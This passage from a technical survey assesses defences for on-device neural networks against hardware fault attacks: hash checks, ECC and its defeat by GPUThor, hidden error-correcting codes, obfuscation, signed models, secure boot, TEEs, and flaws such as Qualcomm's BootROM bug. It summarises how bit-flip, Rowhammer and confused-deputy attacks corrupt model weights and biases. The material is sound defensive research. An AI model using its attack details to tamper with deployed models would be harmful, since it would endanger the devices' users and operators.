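| RADAR | Most large changes to weights | Mainly sign bits of weights | No | 1.8% to 5.3% more time | Simulated chip and flips |
| HASHTAG | Hashed layers only | Hashed layers only | No | Under 1% more time, 257 bytes per layer | Simulated flips, timed on an edge board |
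| NeuroPots | Decoy weights only | Decoy weights only | No | 1.1% to 9.7% more time, up to 1.9 points of accuracy | Simulated flips |
| BitShield | Only if it disturbs the gradient check | Code, and most harmful flips in weights | Possibly | 0.4% to 8.2% more time | Simulated flips on a server |
| Reference inputs | If the test outputs change | If the test outputs change | Only during the test | One extra run per test | Used on a real accelerator to confirm reloads |
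| Repeated inference | No | No | Yes, unless the fault recurs | At least twice the time | Recommended after accelerator tests |
| DeepDyve | If the two models disagree | If the two models disagree | If the two models disagree | 9.1% more computation | Simulated flips |

For a microcontroller with a small model, few checks are better than the full hash. The partial checks cover less because they were designed for networks with millions of weights, where rereading every byte is slow. The person detector is small enough for the device to hash all of it, including the biases, every few seconds. Of the methods in the table, only repeated inference and DeepDyve compare every answer with a second one, which can reveal a skipped instruction. A device that has to withstand glitches therefore needs one of them as well as a hash.

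### Where the reference value is kept

All of these checks except repeated inference need something the attacker cannot change. RADAR and HASHTAG keep their reference values and secrets in working memory on the processor chip, which Rowhammer attacks on main memory cannot reach. The device's maker must reserve this memory and keep other programs out of it, which the developer of a phone app generally cannot do. On a microcontroller, any code in the program can access the on-chip memory, and a magnetic pulse or a laser can disturb it.

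Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that HASHTAG's secrets would be safe even in main memory, because they occupy less than 5 kilobytes and Rowhammer would rarely hit so small a target. That argument looks weaker now that Abumandour and colleagues have hit similarly small groups of biases on a real computer. But a random flip in a stored hash would only cause a false alarm. To conceal a change in the weights, an attacker would have to turn the stored hash into exactly the right new value. An attacker is more likely to set off alarms repeatedly to keep the device reloading its model.

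NeuroPots puts its detector and spare copies of the decoy weights in a trusted execution environment, so the processor's maker and whoever configures that environment are responsible for protecting them. BitShield keeps its reference values in the program itself, where an attacker can flip them too. Its protection depends on how many places an attacker would have to change together, and none of the simulated attackers found enough weak memory cells to change them all. The reference pictures also have to stay secret, since someone who edits the model file could otherwise make the altered model answer them correctly.

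Reference values in working memory disappear when the device powers off, so it has to reload them from storage at each start. As with any stored hash, an attacker who can write to that storage can replace them along with the model, unless the developer has signed them.

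## Tests of methods that repair or tolerate faults

A device that detects a corrupted model needs to restore the correct parameters, or at least keep giving useful answers without them. The simplest fix is to reload the model. This requires no new technology, so more elaborate methods have to offer something reloading does not.

### Spare copies of the model

Reloading is quick for a small model. If the flash chip that stores the person detector supplies 10 megabytes per second, copying the model's 250,000 bytes takes 0.025 seconds and hashing the new copy takes about 0.16 seconds. A device that classifies ten pictures a second would therefore miss about two pictures. Reloading also repaired every collapse that Kučerák and colleagues caused with magnetic pulses on the Neural Compute Stick 2.

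The device needs an intact copy of the weights to load. A detector that reads its weights directly from flash has only one copy unless the manufacturer stores a second, which would take up less than 2% of a 16-megabyte chip. A second copy protects against ageing flash cells but not against someone who can write to the flash and so edit both copies.

A device with no integrity check can still reload its model on a timer. If it reloads every hour, a flipped bit in working memory affects its answers for half an hour on average. But on a computer that also runs other people's programs, frequent reloading may help an attacker. Abumandour and colleagues steered the model's biases onto weak memory cells while the victim's program was loading the model, so each reload would give an attacker another chance to do the same.

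The device can also keep three copies of the model in use and take the majority value of each bit. If each bit flips with probability p, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three copies of a bit have flipped, which has a probability of about 3p². With one flip per 10,000 bits, a 1-megabyte model contains about 800 wrong bits without protection and an average of 0.24 after the vote. The three copies take up three times the storage.

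Tripling only the biases and other high-precision parameters takes much less extra storage, which Abumandour measured at 3.7%. It would also hinder his later attack, because the attacker would have to flip the same bit in two of the three copies, and the attack was designed to avoid needing that precision.

Extra copies of the weights do not help when the processor skips an instruction. Repairing that kind of error requires running the network three times and taking the majority vote, as described earlier, which uses three times the energy.

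### Error-correcting code

ECC repairs data as the processor reads it. The common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Seven of them each record whether a group of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, and every bit belongs to a different combination of groups. When the hardware reads the data, it repeats the seven checks. If one bit has flipped, the check fails for every group that contains it, and the combination of failed checks identifies the bit. Seven checks have 128 possible combinations of results, which is enough for the 71 bits they cover and the case where every check passes.

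The eighth check bit records whether the whole word contains an odd or an even number of 1s. One flip changes this, and a second changes it back. If some of the seven counts are wrong but the eighth is right, the hardware detects that two bits have flipped but can't identify which two, so it reports an error. Three flips look like one, so the hardware often "repairs" a correct bit, which leaves four wrong bits and no error report.

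Suppose again that faults flip one bit in 10,000 at random. A 1-megabyte model fills 125,000 words, or 9 million bits including the check bits, so about 900 bits flip. The expected number of words with two or more flips is about

125,000 × (72 × 71 / 2) × (1/10,000)² ≈ 3.2

ECC repairs the roughly 890 words with a single flip. It reports the other three, which have two flips each, but cannot repair them. The chance that even one word has three flips is below 1%. The number of words with two flips is proportional to the square of the flip rate, so a memory with a tenth as many flips has a hundredth as many words that ECC cannot repair.

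The three remaining words contain 24 int8 weights, or six 32-bit biases. Since the hardware reports them, the device can fetch just those words from its stored copy. It should also periodically write repaired words back to memory. Otherwise a single flip stays in place, and a second may hit the same word months later.

For the same protection, ECC needs a smaller share of extra storage when the memory handles more bits at once: 7 check bits for 32 bits of data (22%), 8 for 64 (12.5%) and 9 for 128 (7%). ECC can also slow down writing, because changing one byte of a word means reading the rest to compute new check bits. This affects intermediate results much more than weights, which hardly ever change.

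ECC protects only the memory that contains it. If a microcontroller has ECC in its working memory but reads its weights from a separate flash chip, the weights are unprotected. ECC is also unsuited to damage on the scale seen in the magnetic-pulse experiment by Breier and colleagues, where pulses flipped an average of four or five of every 72 bits.

### Rowhammer against memory with ECC

Some manufacturers build ECC into the memory chip itself (on-die ECC). The chip corrects errors before it sends the data, so the processor may receive no sign that a bit had flipped. Phone memory has included this protection for years. The study of 1,580 chips mentioned earlier, *Revisiting RowHammer* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2020), included 520 LPDDR4 chips. The researchers disabled every defence they could, but the ECC in the LPDDR4 chips cannot be turned off.

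Rowhammer flipped bits in these chips despite their on-die ECC. The most vulnerable chip produced its first visible flip after the researchers had opened the two neighbouring rows 4,800 times each, compared with 10,000 times for the most vulnerable DDR4 chips. A code that repairs one flip per word would hide isolated flips, so the visible flips presumably came from words with more than one. The test shows that on-die ECC alone was insufficient. It does not show how easily an app could attack a current phone, because the chips are now at least six years old and the other defences were off.

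The strongest recent tests of ECC used graphics cards. *GPUHammer* reports eight bit flips across four banks (separately addressed sections) of memory on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card. The researchers used four of these flips to attack five image classifiers stored in 16-bit floating point. Two flips that hit the top exponent bit of a weight each reduced accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect.

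ECC was off in these tests, as it is by default on such cards. Every flip was in a different row, so ECC could have repaired them all. The researchers found that turning it on took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. In July 2025, Nvidia urged its customers to turn it on (The Hacker News, 2025).

A year later, a stronger attack by the same group bypassed it. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered four banks on each of four workstation cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off, and counted the 16-byte blocks that contained more than one bit flip.

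| Card | Bit flips in four banks | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

The A5000 had five times as many flips as the A4000 in the same amount of memory, but 24 times as many double flips. This is close to the square law in the worked example. Across all four cards, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flips, compared with about 335 expected if the flips had landed at random. An attack that causes enough flips can therefore overwhelm ECC without aiming two at the same block.

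Lin and colleagues could turn on ECC only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that does not offer the setting. Across four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, about one per hour. They also caused one silent error, in which three bits flipped and the hardware changed a fourth while reporting a successful repair. They thus showed that GPUThor can defeat ECC on one card. The common claim that it does so on all four is an extrapolation, though the double flips on the other three make it plausible.

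From these errors, Lin and colleagues infer that each byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data. The real scheme must differ in some detail, because 16 bytes is 128 bits, and eight check bits can guarantee repair of one flip and detection of two for at most 120 data bits. They also found that the hardware changes more bits when it fails to repair a word. After the 94 detected errors, the data contained 2 to 13 wrong bits, so a program should never use it.

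These cards keep running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error, so a program can briefly use the corrupted data. The card then stops every program and needs a reset. The researchers used both this delay and the silent error to access memory that should have been off limits to their program. With the silent error, they also took full control of the host computer, after four days of preparation. They did not attack a neural network with ECC on, but most of the errors would have stopped the network instead of leaving it to give wrong answers for months. Stopping is an improvement for a camera that can restart, but less of one for a machine that must keep running.

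The cards also replace a damaged row of memory with a spare after each error they cannot correct. Unlike reloading, this deals with worn-out cells. Each bank has eight spare rows, and the attack used up all eight in one bank of the A6000 within 18 hours.

ECC still repaired nearly all the flips, and each repair adds to an error count the operator can read. An attack on this scale would cause hundreds of repairs for every error that gets through. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the researchers advise operators to watch these counts, avoid sharing a card between customers and restrict untrusted programs.

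None of the four cards is an edge device. They have 16 to 48 gigabytes of a fast memory type that phones and microcontrollers do not use, and the attacker must be able to run a program on the card. The arithmetic of double flips still applies to smaller devices, because it is the same in any memory with this kind of code.

### Check bits hidden in the weights

A developer who cannot change the memory hardware can store check bits inside the model. The low-order bits of most weights hardly affect the answers, so software can overwrite some of them with check bits for the high-order bits without making the model larger.

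The preprint *SANAI* describes a recent version of this idea. A program flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures how far accuracy falls. It then protects the most fragile layers until they make up a chosen share of the weights, typically 20% for networks that classify small photographs into ten categories and 40% for those with 1,000 categories. Within these layers, it protects only the top three to five bits of each weight. With three bits protected, a single flip in an unprotected bit can change an int8 weight by at most 16 steps out of 255.

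The code can repair up to 12 flips, far more than ordinary ECC, but it needs 88 check bits for every 48 protected bits. The check bits go into the low-order bits of the robust layers, where a secret key determines how to read them. At most about 48% of a model can be protected this way before the check bits spill into the protected layers. In tests on small photographs, embedding the check bits did not measurably change accuracy. It does change the weights, so the developer has to compute any hash or signature afterwards.

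The preprint derives a law for when the code fails. If each of the n bits in a codeword (a group of protected bits with its check bits) flips with probability p, and the code can repair t flips, the chance of failure is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t + 1 to n

If a fraction p of the bits flip, a codeword of n bits contains np flips on average, so a code that repairs t flips per codeword is reliable only while p is well below t/n. A larger t does not help if n grows proportionally faster. In a test on ResNet-50 with 23% of its weights protected and 12% of the bits flipped, accuracy was 9% with a code that repairs 8 of 127 bits (6.3%) and 77% with one that repairs 12 of 127 (9.4%). A code that repairs 20 of 255 (7.8%) left accuracy at 76%, even though it repairs more flips per codeword than the other two.

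The table gives accuracy for several int8 networks with the strong code.

| Network | Categories | No flips | 6% of bits flipped | 12% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, with learned scales | 10 | 95.0% | 78.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 100 | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Swin-T | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.4% | 83.4% |
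| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The abstract's claim that accuracy drops by no more than about one percentage point at error rates up to 12% is too broad, because two networks lost 8 to 10 points. The version of ResNet-18 that learned its quantization scales during training lost most of its accuracy, though protecting about twice as many weights restored it to 86%. EfficientNet-B0 is the most relevant to phones because it is compact.

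These figures also assume that faults hit only the protected layers and not the layers holding the check bits, which makes repair much easier. At a 12% flip rate, the 48 protected bits of a codeword contain about six flips on average, and by the formula only 0.35% of codewords have more than 12, the most the code can repair. If the check bits flip at the same rate, a codeword contains about 15 flips on average, which is over that limit. The preprint reports one test of this harder case. ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 10.8% without protection. The formula alone does not explain this result, because it predicts that most of the codewords would fail.

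The assumption that the check bits stay correct may hold for Rowhammer, which affects particular rows. It is harder to defend when the whole memory chip is ageing or running at too low a voltage, unless the manufacturer puts the check bits in a more reliable part of the memory.

An error rate of 12% is extreme, leaving at least one wrong bit in almost two-thirds of int8 weights. A device with memory that bad would benefit more from new memory or a higher voltage than from a code. At lower rates, SANAI's advantage over ordinary ECC is that it takes up no extra storage. Its advantage over earlier hidden codes is fairly small. With clustered errors in 6% of the bits, it retained 97% of the original accuracy on average, while the best earlier method, E3-CODE-H, retained 94%. The preprint took the earlier methods' results from tests on differently trained networks, so the three-point gap is weak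 evidence that SANAI is better.

An attacker can overload an error-correcting code by concentrating bit flips in a few codewords. One test used progressive bit search to choose 500 flips in ResNet-18. When neighbouring weights shared a codeword, 22 codewords received more flips than the lighter code used in this test could repair, and accuracy stayed at 10%. When the secret key scattered neighbouring weights across codewords, no codeword received more than three of the same flips, and accuracy returned to 94.9%. On the version of ResNet-18 with 1,000 categories, the code repaired every codeword, but accuracy was only 1.5% because the attack had also flipped bits among the 90% of weights that the code did not protect. Compact networks were also harder to protect, and two reached only 64% and 10% accuracy even with the strong code.

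SANAI protects only the weights. An attacker who flips bits in the biases would bypass it, so a developer would have to protect the biases separately, for example by keeping three copies of them.

The researchers also designed a circuit to check the weights on their way to a small accelerator, and calculated that it would add 0.41% to the chip's area. This circuit detects errors but leaves the repair to software, and it uses a weaker code than the one in the accuracy tests. The abstract gives the 0.41% alongside the 12% error rate, but the two figures describe different designs. At a 12% error rate, the circuit would flag nearly every block of weights, and the software would be repairing blocks constantly. The researchers also designed a circuit that repairs errors itself, but it needed a 140-kilobyte buffer, as large as the test network's whole weight file. It also made wrong repairs to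 almost half of the blocks that had more flips than it could handle.

### Networks that tolerate wrong numbers

Other methods leave the corrupted bits in place and try to reduce their effect. One flips random bits during training so that the network learns weights that still work when some are wrong. This needs the training data, which an app developer who bought the model from a supplier usually does not have. The benefit is also easy to overestimate. Hector and colleagues found an almost threefold spread between training runs of the same ordinary design, so a robust version has to show a difference larger than that.

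Storing weights in one bit greatly raises the number of flips that a search needs, but it lowers accuracy. Yan and colleagues cite a loss of about 4.1 percentage points for BIN, which converts part of a network to one-bit weights during training, and 2.9 points for RA-BNN, which also limits the values passed between layers to −1 and +1. A third method, Aegis, gives the network several points at which it can stop and answer, and picks one at random for each input, so a flip in a late layer affects only some of the answers. Aegis lowers accuracy by 1.2 points.

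Whether these accuracy losses are acceptable depends on the product, but they affect every output, including on the great majority of devices that nobody attacks. Reloading and ECC do not affect accuracy. One-bit weights also leave the 32-bit biases exposed to faults.

Range restriction, which cuts off unusually high values, helps floating-point networks but adds little in int8 networks, whose values are already limited. The Ranger defence did not stop Abumandour and colleagues' attack on the biases. A corrupted bias holds a whole channel at a value that would be normal for some inputs, and a limit on the size of each value cannot detect that.

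### Moving the vulnerable bits

Yan and colleagues' own method, ObfusBFA, is designed to make a carefully planned attack no more harmful than random bit flips. It adds parts to the network that do nothing, which moves the important bits to addresses the attacker cannot predict.

ObfusBFA adds two kinds of dummy parts to the model. One is a layer that multiplies its input by 1 and then applies the activation function a second time. This doesn't change the result for ReLU, since replacing negative values with 0 twice is the same as doing it once, but it does change the result for a function such as sigmoid. The other is a neuron whose weights and bias are all 0. In the program code, ObfusBFA adds do-nothing instructions before the jumps most vulnerable to a bit flip, and at random elsewhere. A program chooses the arrangement at random each time the model loads.

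The added parts did not lower accuracy in any of the tests on program code. The researchers then attacked the code at the addresses that had been vulnerable in the original version, and the protected networks kept their full accuracy. This result largely follows from the design, because the program rejects any arrangement that puts a vulnerable bit at a previously vulnerable address. Yan and colleagues report that ObfusBFA also passed a harder test, against attackers who knew how the defence worked and could flip more bits, and that it reduced the success of four attacks on weights.

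An attacker might discover the new arrangement while the program is running, so the researchers suggest generating another every ten minutes. Each one takes less than a second to generate for the mathematics library they tested. They justify the interval by saying that Rowhammer attacks take several hours, but elsewhere in the paper they say dozens of seconds, which is closer to the DeepHammer figure given earlier. Ten minutes is therefore safe only if discovering the arrangement takes much longer than flipping the bits.

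The method also relies on random flips being harmless, which is not true of biases. Moving the biases within the same weak memory would therefore not protect them against Abumandour and colleagues' attack. Dummy layers might still interfere with an earlier stage of the attack, which uses the network's structure to predict when the victim's program will request memory for the biases. A random number of extra layers would change the order of those requests. Abumandour and colleagues did not test their attack against obfuscation.

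Yan and colleagues ran their tests on a 32-core server. A phone app could similarly rearrange its model at each launch. Rearranging the model is less practical on a microcontroller that reads its weights from flash, because the device would have to rewrite the flash, which wears it out, or copy the model into its limited working memory. Random dummy steps could make a glitch harder to time on such a device, but the researchers tested only flipped bits.

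## Signed models, secure start-up and protected hardware

A device that reloads a damaged model must check that the copy in its storage is genuine. Unlike a checksum, a digital signature can establish this even when an attacker can write to the storage, as long as the device protects the public key and the code that uses it. Manufacturers can protect both with secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage verifies the signature of the next. Some devices also have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory and code the main operating system cannot read or change.

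### Signing the model

A model often ships with other files that affect its answers. The person detector, for example, may come with a list of labels, and swapping "person" and "no person" in that list would reverse every answer without changing a weight. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a signature format that covers all the files together, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The recipient's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and verifies the signature. An attacker who changes a weight or a label would also have to change the list, and cannot sign the new list without the private key. The signature is in a separate file, so the model's own format stays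 the same.

The signer can use a company certificate, a plain key pair or Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to a login identity so that the signer has no long-term key to protect. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software for the format, also works with hardware devices that hold the private key. These devices make the key harder to copy, which matters because anyone with a copy can sign altered models. They do not help if an intruder alters the model on the build computer before the developer signs it.

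The recipient also has to check who signed the model, since an attacker can alter a model and sign it with their own key. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of its Granite models, gives a verification command that includes the expected signer, an IBM address. Users run it themselves after downloading the model. Nvidia's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification.

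A signature from such a catalogue no longer matches once the developer converts the model to int8 for a phone or a doorbell. The developer therefore has to verify the download, convert and test the model, and then sign the converted file.

### Verifying the signature on the device

OpenSSF's tools for the format are a command-line program and a Python library, which suit build computers and servers. Ordinary microcontroller firmware cannot run either one, but a manufacturer could write a small verifier for the same format. In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues said that other integrations were planned.

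The common runtimes leave integrity checks to the developer. Google's sample code for TensorFlow Lite Micro checks only the file format's version. In tests by Agyemang and colleagues, Apple's Core ML framework loaded edited weights. Thistle's loader for .tflite files verifies a signature, but a developer has to choose it over the standard loader.

The public key must be stored where the attacker cannot change it. On a phone, the developer can put it in the app's package, which the operating system verifies at installation. The app can then use the key to verify models it downloads later. On a microcontroller, the key can be part of the main program, which secure boot verifies.

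The device should verify the copy it is going to run. If an app verifies a file, closes it and opens it again to load the model, another program with write access could replace the file in between. The app can prevent this by first copying the model into its own memory and verifying that copy. A detector that reads its weights directly from flash has to verify them there. Verification requires hashing the model, which takes about 0.16 seconds for the person detector in the earlier example, and one public-key calculation, which takes the same time whatever the model's size.

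A signature doesn't protect the model after the device has loaded it. Magnetic pulses and Rowhammer can still change the weights in memory, as the earlier experiments showed. Larger computers have the same weakness. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes a demonstration by the security company Eclypsium, which remotely altered a model's weights on an Nvidia data-centre platform. The attack took less than a minute but only worked with certain security settings turned off.

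### Refusing an old version

An old model with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker can put it back on the device. To refuse it, the device needs a version number inside the signed data and a stored minimum version that can only increase.

Suppose version 5 of a model removes a backdoor that was in version 4. The device installs version 5, confirms that it works and raises the minimum version it will accept to 5. If an attacker later restores version 4, the device refuses to load it because its version number is too low, even though its signature is valid. The attacker cannot change the 4 to a 5 because the signature covers the version number.

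The minimum model version must not be stored in ordinary flash, since an attacker could restore its old value along with the old model. Many chips have fuses for this purpose, which the chip can burn but never repair. If a chip has 16 of these fuses and burns one for each increase, the manufacturer can raise the minimum only 16 times, so it makes sense to raise it only for releases that fix a serious flaw. Raising it too early is also risky, because the device cannot go back to the old model if the new one turns out to be faulty.

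In 2025, the OpenSSF group was still working on adding details such as the model's version to its signature format. A manufacturer that used the format at that stage had to add its own protection against old versions.

### Secure boot

A signature check is only as trustworthy as the program that performs it. Secure boot protects this program by starting from code that nobody can change. Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) describes the sequence on a phone. When the device powers on, the processor runs the BootROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip. The BootROM verifies the signature of the next program before starting it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If an attacker changes any of these later programs in storage, its signature no longer matches and the device does not start it.

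On many microcontrollers, secure boot can protect the model without a separate check. Developers who follow TensorFlow's advice compile the model into the program as a constant array, so a signature on the whole program also covers the weights. A model that the manufacturer stores and updates separately still needs its own check.

Many cheap products do not verify their software. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* describes how engineer Chaz Schlarp used an AI model to modify the built-in software of a webcam, a microphone, a monitor, a video capture stick and a small light. Only the light had any integrity protection, and he bypassed it easily. He did not attack neural networks, but a camera that accepts altered software cannot protect a model that is part of that software.

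Secure boot also does not guarantee that a device stays secure after it has started, because the correct operating system can still have flaws that let an attacker take control while it is running. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *FlexServe* that the Linux kernel, on which Android is built, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities. They assume that secure boot loads an intact kernel and that an attacker may take it over later.

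### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a server check what software a device has started before the server trusts the device. During start-up, each stage hashes the next and records the hash in protected hardware. The server later sends the device a random number, and the device signs that number and the recorded hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. The server then compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an answer the device gave before the attack.

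In *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Lahiri (2026) recommends that organizations verify edge systems before releasing models, credentials or sensitive data to them. Verification can also protect a company that relies on a device's answers. For example, a bank could require hashes of the phone's software and face-recognition model, and reject a login if the phone had loaded an altered model.

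*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites a lightweight attestation scheme for machine learning on small edge devices. But attestation reports hashes taken when the model is loaded, so a phone's report still looks correct if a bit is flipped later. Attestation also depends on the hardware that signs the report. Researchers at ETH Zurich found a flaw in AMD's EPYC server processors that could let a dishonest cloud provider forge attestations, according to The New Indian Express. AMD has issued patches.

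### Running a model inside a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect a model while it is in use. On phones, the usual TEE is Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for the operating system and apps, and a secure world for a few trusted programs. The hardware prevents the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory, even if an attacker controls the operating system.

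Phone makers designed the secure world for small jobs such as storing keys. They set aside a limited amount of memory for it when the phone starts, and TrustZone can protect only a few regions (eight, for example), each of them one unbroken stretch of physical memory. A large language model does not fit. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each, needs 7.5 gigabytes for its weights alone. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps, and finding an unbroken stretch that large when a user asks a question is slow.

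The accelerator is also hard to switch between the normal and secure worlds. The hardware can assign it to either one, but its driver (the software that controls it) keeps track of the accelerator's state and cannot easily transfer that state. According to Wu and colleagues, existing phones therefore leave the accelerator in the normal world, and a model in the secure world has to run on the main processor.

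Wu and colleagues measured the effects by running Llama 3.1 on a small computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, using a prompt of 128 tokens (pieces of words).

| Measurement | Without TrustZone protection | With TrustZone protection |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reserve 8 gigabytes of memory | 0.56 s | 6.44 s |
| Calculation time before the first token of the answer | 1.94 s, on the accelerator | 30.06 s, on the main processor |
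| Speed of a database running alongside | 1,546 transactions per second | 883, with 8 gigabytes kept in the secure world |

The calculation took 15 times as long without the accelerator. Releasing the memory after each answer would free it for the database, but the first token then took about 2.5 times as long to arrive because the secure world had to load the model again.

In FlexServe, the operating system decides which pages of memory to lend to the model but cannot read or change them while they are on loan. A small supervising program removes these pages from the tables through which the operating system and other hardware reach memory, and restores them when the phone needs the memory back. It controls access to the accelerator in a similar way. FlexServe produced the first token about 10 times faster on average than a simple TrustZone design, and 2.4 times faster than an improved design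 that could also use the accelerator. Other programs ran at 97.2% of their normal speed.

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in earlier designs with the whole network in the TEE. These designs either ran only on the main processor or needed major changes to the chipmaker's closed software. Their paper, *ASGARD*, adds the accelerator to a TEE based on virtual machines and reports almost no slowdown on an Android board. Other designs run part of the network outside the TEE, which saves memory and time but leaves the weights outside it open to tampering.

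Memory is a smaller obstacle for the networks that most phone apps use. A face-recognition model of a few megabytes could fit in the secure world, though it would still lose access to the accelerator. A manufacturer could also keep such a model in normal memory and have a program in the secure world hash it at intervals. TrustZone permits this because the secure world can read the normal world's memory. The operating system would not be able to access the reference hash.

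Some newer Arm microcontrollers, such as those with a Cortex-M33, have a version of TrustZone, but the Cortex-M3 and M4 chips in the laser and pulse experiments do not. A 250-kilobyte model may fit in the protected part of a chip with TrustZone, but the main threat to microcontrollers is physical, and a TEE's access rules do not stop a magnetic pulse from changing a value or making the processor skip an instruction.

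Wu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the protection they claim for FlexServe. It also can't protect the inputs and outputs of an ordinary app, which pass through the normal world. If a face-recognition model in the secure world rejects a stranger, an attacker who controls the operating system can change the answer before the app receives it. The app that acts on the answer therefore needs protection too.

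Rowhammer is also a concern, because phones normally keep secure memory in the same DRAM chips as normal memory. A contiguous secure region borders normal memory only at its edges, but FlexServe's pages can be scattered among those of other programs. Scattered pages may give an attacker more rows from which to disturb the model, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

Hardware can detect such changes by checking data each time it reads from memory outside the chip. For each block of data, the chip stores a tag computed with a secret key and verifies it at every read. An attacker could still put back an old block together with its old tag, so some designs hash the tags in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, until a single value remains. The chip stores that value internally, and if an old block is restored, the recomputed value won't match it. Fetching the tags and hashes takes extra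 time. *SeDA* (2025) proposes a more efficient way to arrange these checks for accelerators and reports that it reduced the overhead by about 12% in simulations of both a server chip and an edge chip. These checks would detect a bit flipped in external memory before the accelerator used it, but not a fault inside the accelerator's circuits.

### Core ML encryption

Apple lets developers encrypt the models in their iPhone apps, and *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) examines how this works. Apple's development software encrypts the compiled model with AES-128, a standard cipher, and uploads the key to Apple's servers. The phone fetches the key when the user first opens the app, and Apple's copy-protection system, FairPlay, manages the key. Pastuszak could not extract the key or decrypt the model, but could still use the model by taking control of a running app and sending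 it inputs of his choice.

This kind of encryption keeps the stored weights secret, but his analysis does not show whether it also authenticates them. He found a key and an initialization vector (a starting value for the encryption), but AES-based methods may use such a vector whether or not they detect changes. He does not mention an authentication tag or a test with an altered file.

A developer could test this by changing single bytes throughout an encrypted model and checking whether Core ML rejects every altered copy. A few rejections would not show that Core ML checks the model's integrity, because a changed byte may scramble data that Core ML needs to read the file. Without such a test or a clear statement from Apple, a developer should not treat an encrypted model as verified. This matters most for models the app downloads after installation, because the signature on the app's package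 does not cover them.

### The flaw in Qualcomm's start-up code

Secure boot fails if the first program in the sequence has a flaw. In *KLCERT-25-012* (20 April 2026), Kaspersky's industrial security team, ICS CERT, disclosed such a flaw in the BootROM of seven Qualcomm chip series: MDM9x07, MDM9x45, MDM9x65, MSM8909, MSM8916, MSM8952 and SDX50. An attacker with physical access can bypass secure boot and run any program with the highest privileges. The advisory rates the attack as highly complex, but according to a later Kaspersky article, a few minutes with the device can be enough.

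The affected chips are in budget smartphones, car control units, payment terminals, smart-home products and industrial equipment. Qualcomm confirmed the flaw, which Kaspersky had reported in March 2025, and promised to remove it from future chips. The company cannot repair existing chips, because nobody can rewrite a BootROM. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists the flaw's severity as 6.9 out of 10 in a summary of Qualcomm's May bulletin. It lists another flaw, which attackers can exploit remotely, at 9.8.

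Kaspersky did not attack a neural network, but someone who controls the device from the first stages of start-up can replace a stored model, the public key or the program that verifies the signature. Signing the model would therefore not protect it. Attestation would also be doubtful, because the attacker's program could be running before the device records its first hash.

Kaspersky could not confirm that malicious code survives a complete loss of power and thinks it most likely does not. An altered model might survive if the attacker had written it to the device's storage and left the original software in place, because the device would load it at the next normal start. The device would reject the altered model if it verified the model at every start, but would keep using it if it verified the model only at installation.

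### Accelerators that act for malicious apps

An operating system normally prevents one app from changing another app's memory. An accelerator often reads and writes memory directly, and may lack information about which app is allowed to use which part. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) investigated whether a malicious app could exploit this to make an accelerator do something the app isn't allowed to do. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because the app tricks a component with more authority into acting for it.

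They studied seven accelerators, one each from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, Amazon Web Services and Rockchip, and concluded that such attacks are feasible on six. They estimate that the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the findings.

If a malicious app can make the accelerator write to another app's memory, it can change a model after the device has verified it. Such an attack would be easier than Rowhammer, because the model would not have to be stored in weak memory cells. It would also be more precise, because a direct write can set a whole weight or bias to any value. A signature check at load time would not detect the change, but a run-time hash check could, provided the attacker could not also alter the reference hash.

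The result applies most directly to edge computers and embedded boards. The vendors listed do not include Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung or MediaTek, whose chips run most phones, so those phones' accelerators may be better or worse. On a microcontroller that runs only the manufacturer's program, there is no malicious app to issue the request.

Danduri and Machiry propose checking each request to the accelerator when it arrives. In simulation, the check made programs take about 15% longer to run. Checking requests addresses the cause, whereas signing the model does not restrict what an accelerator can write to.

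### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

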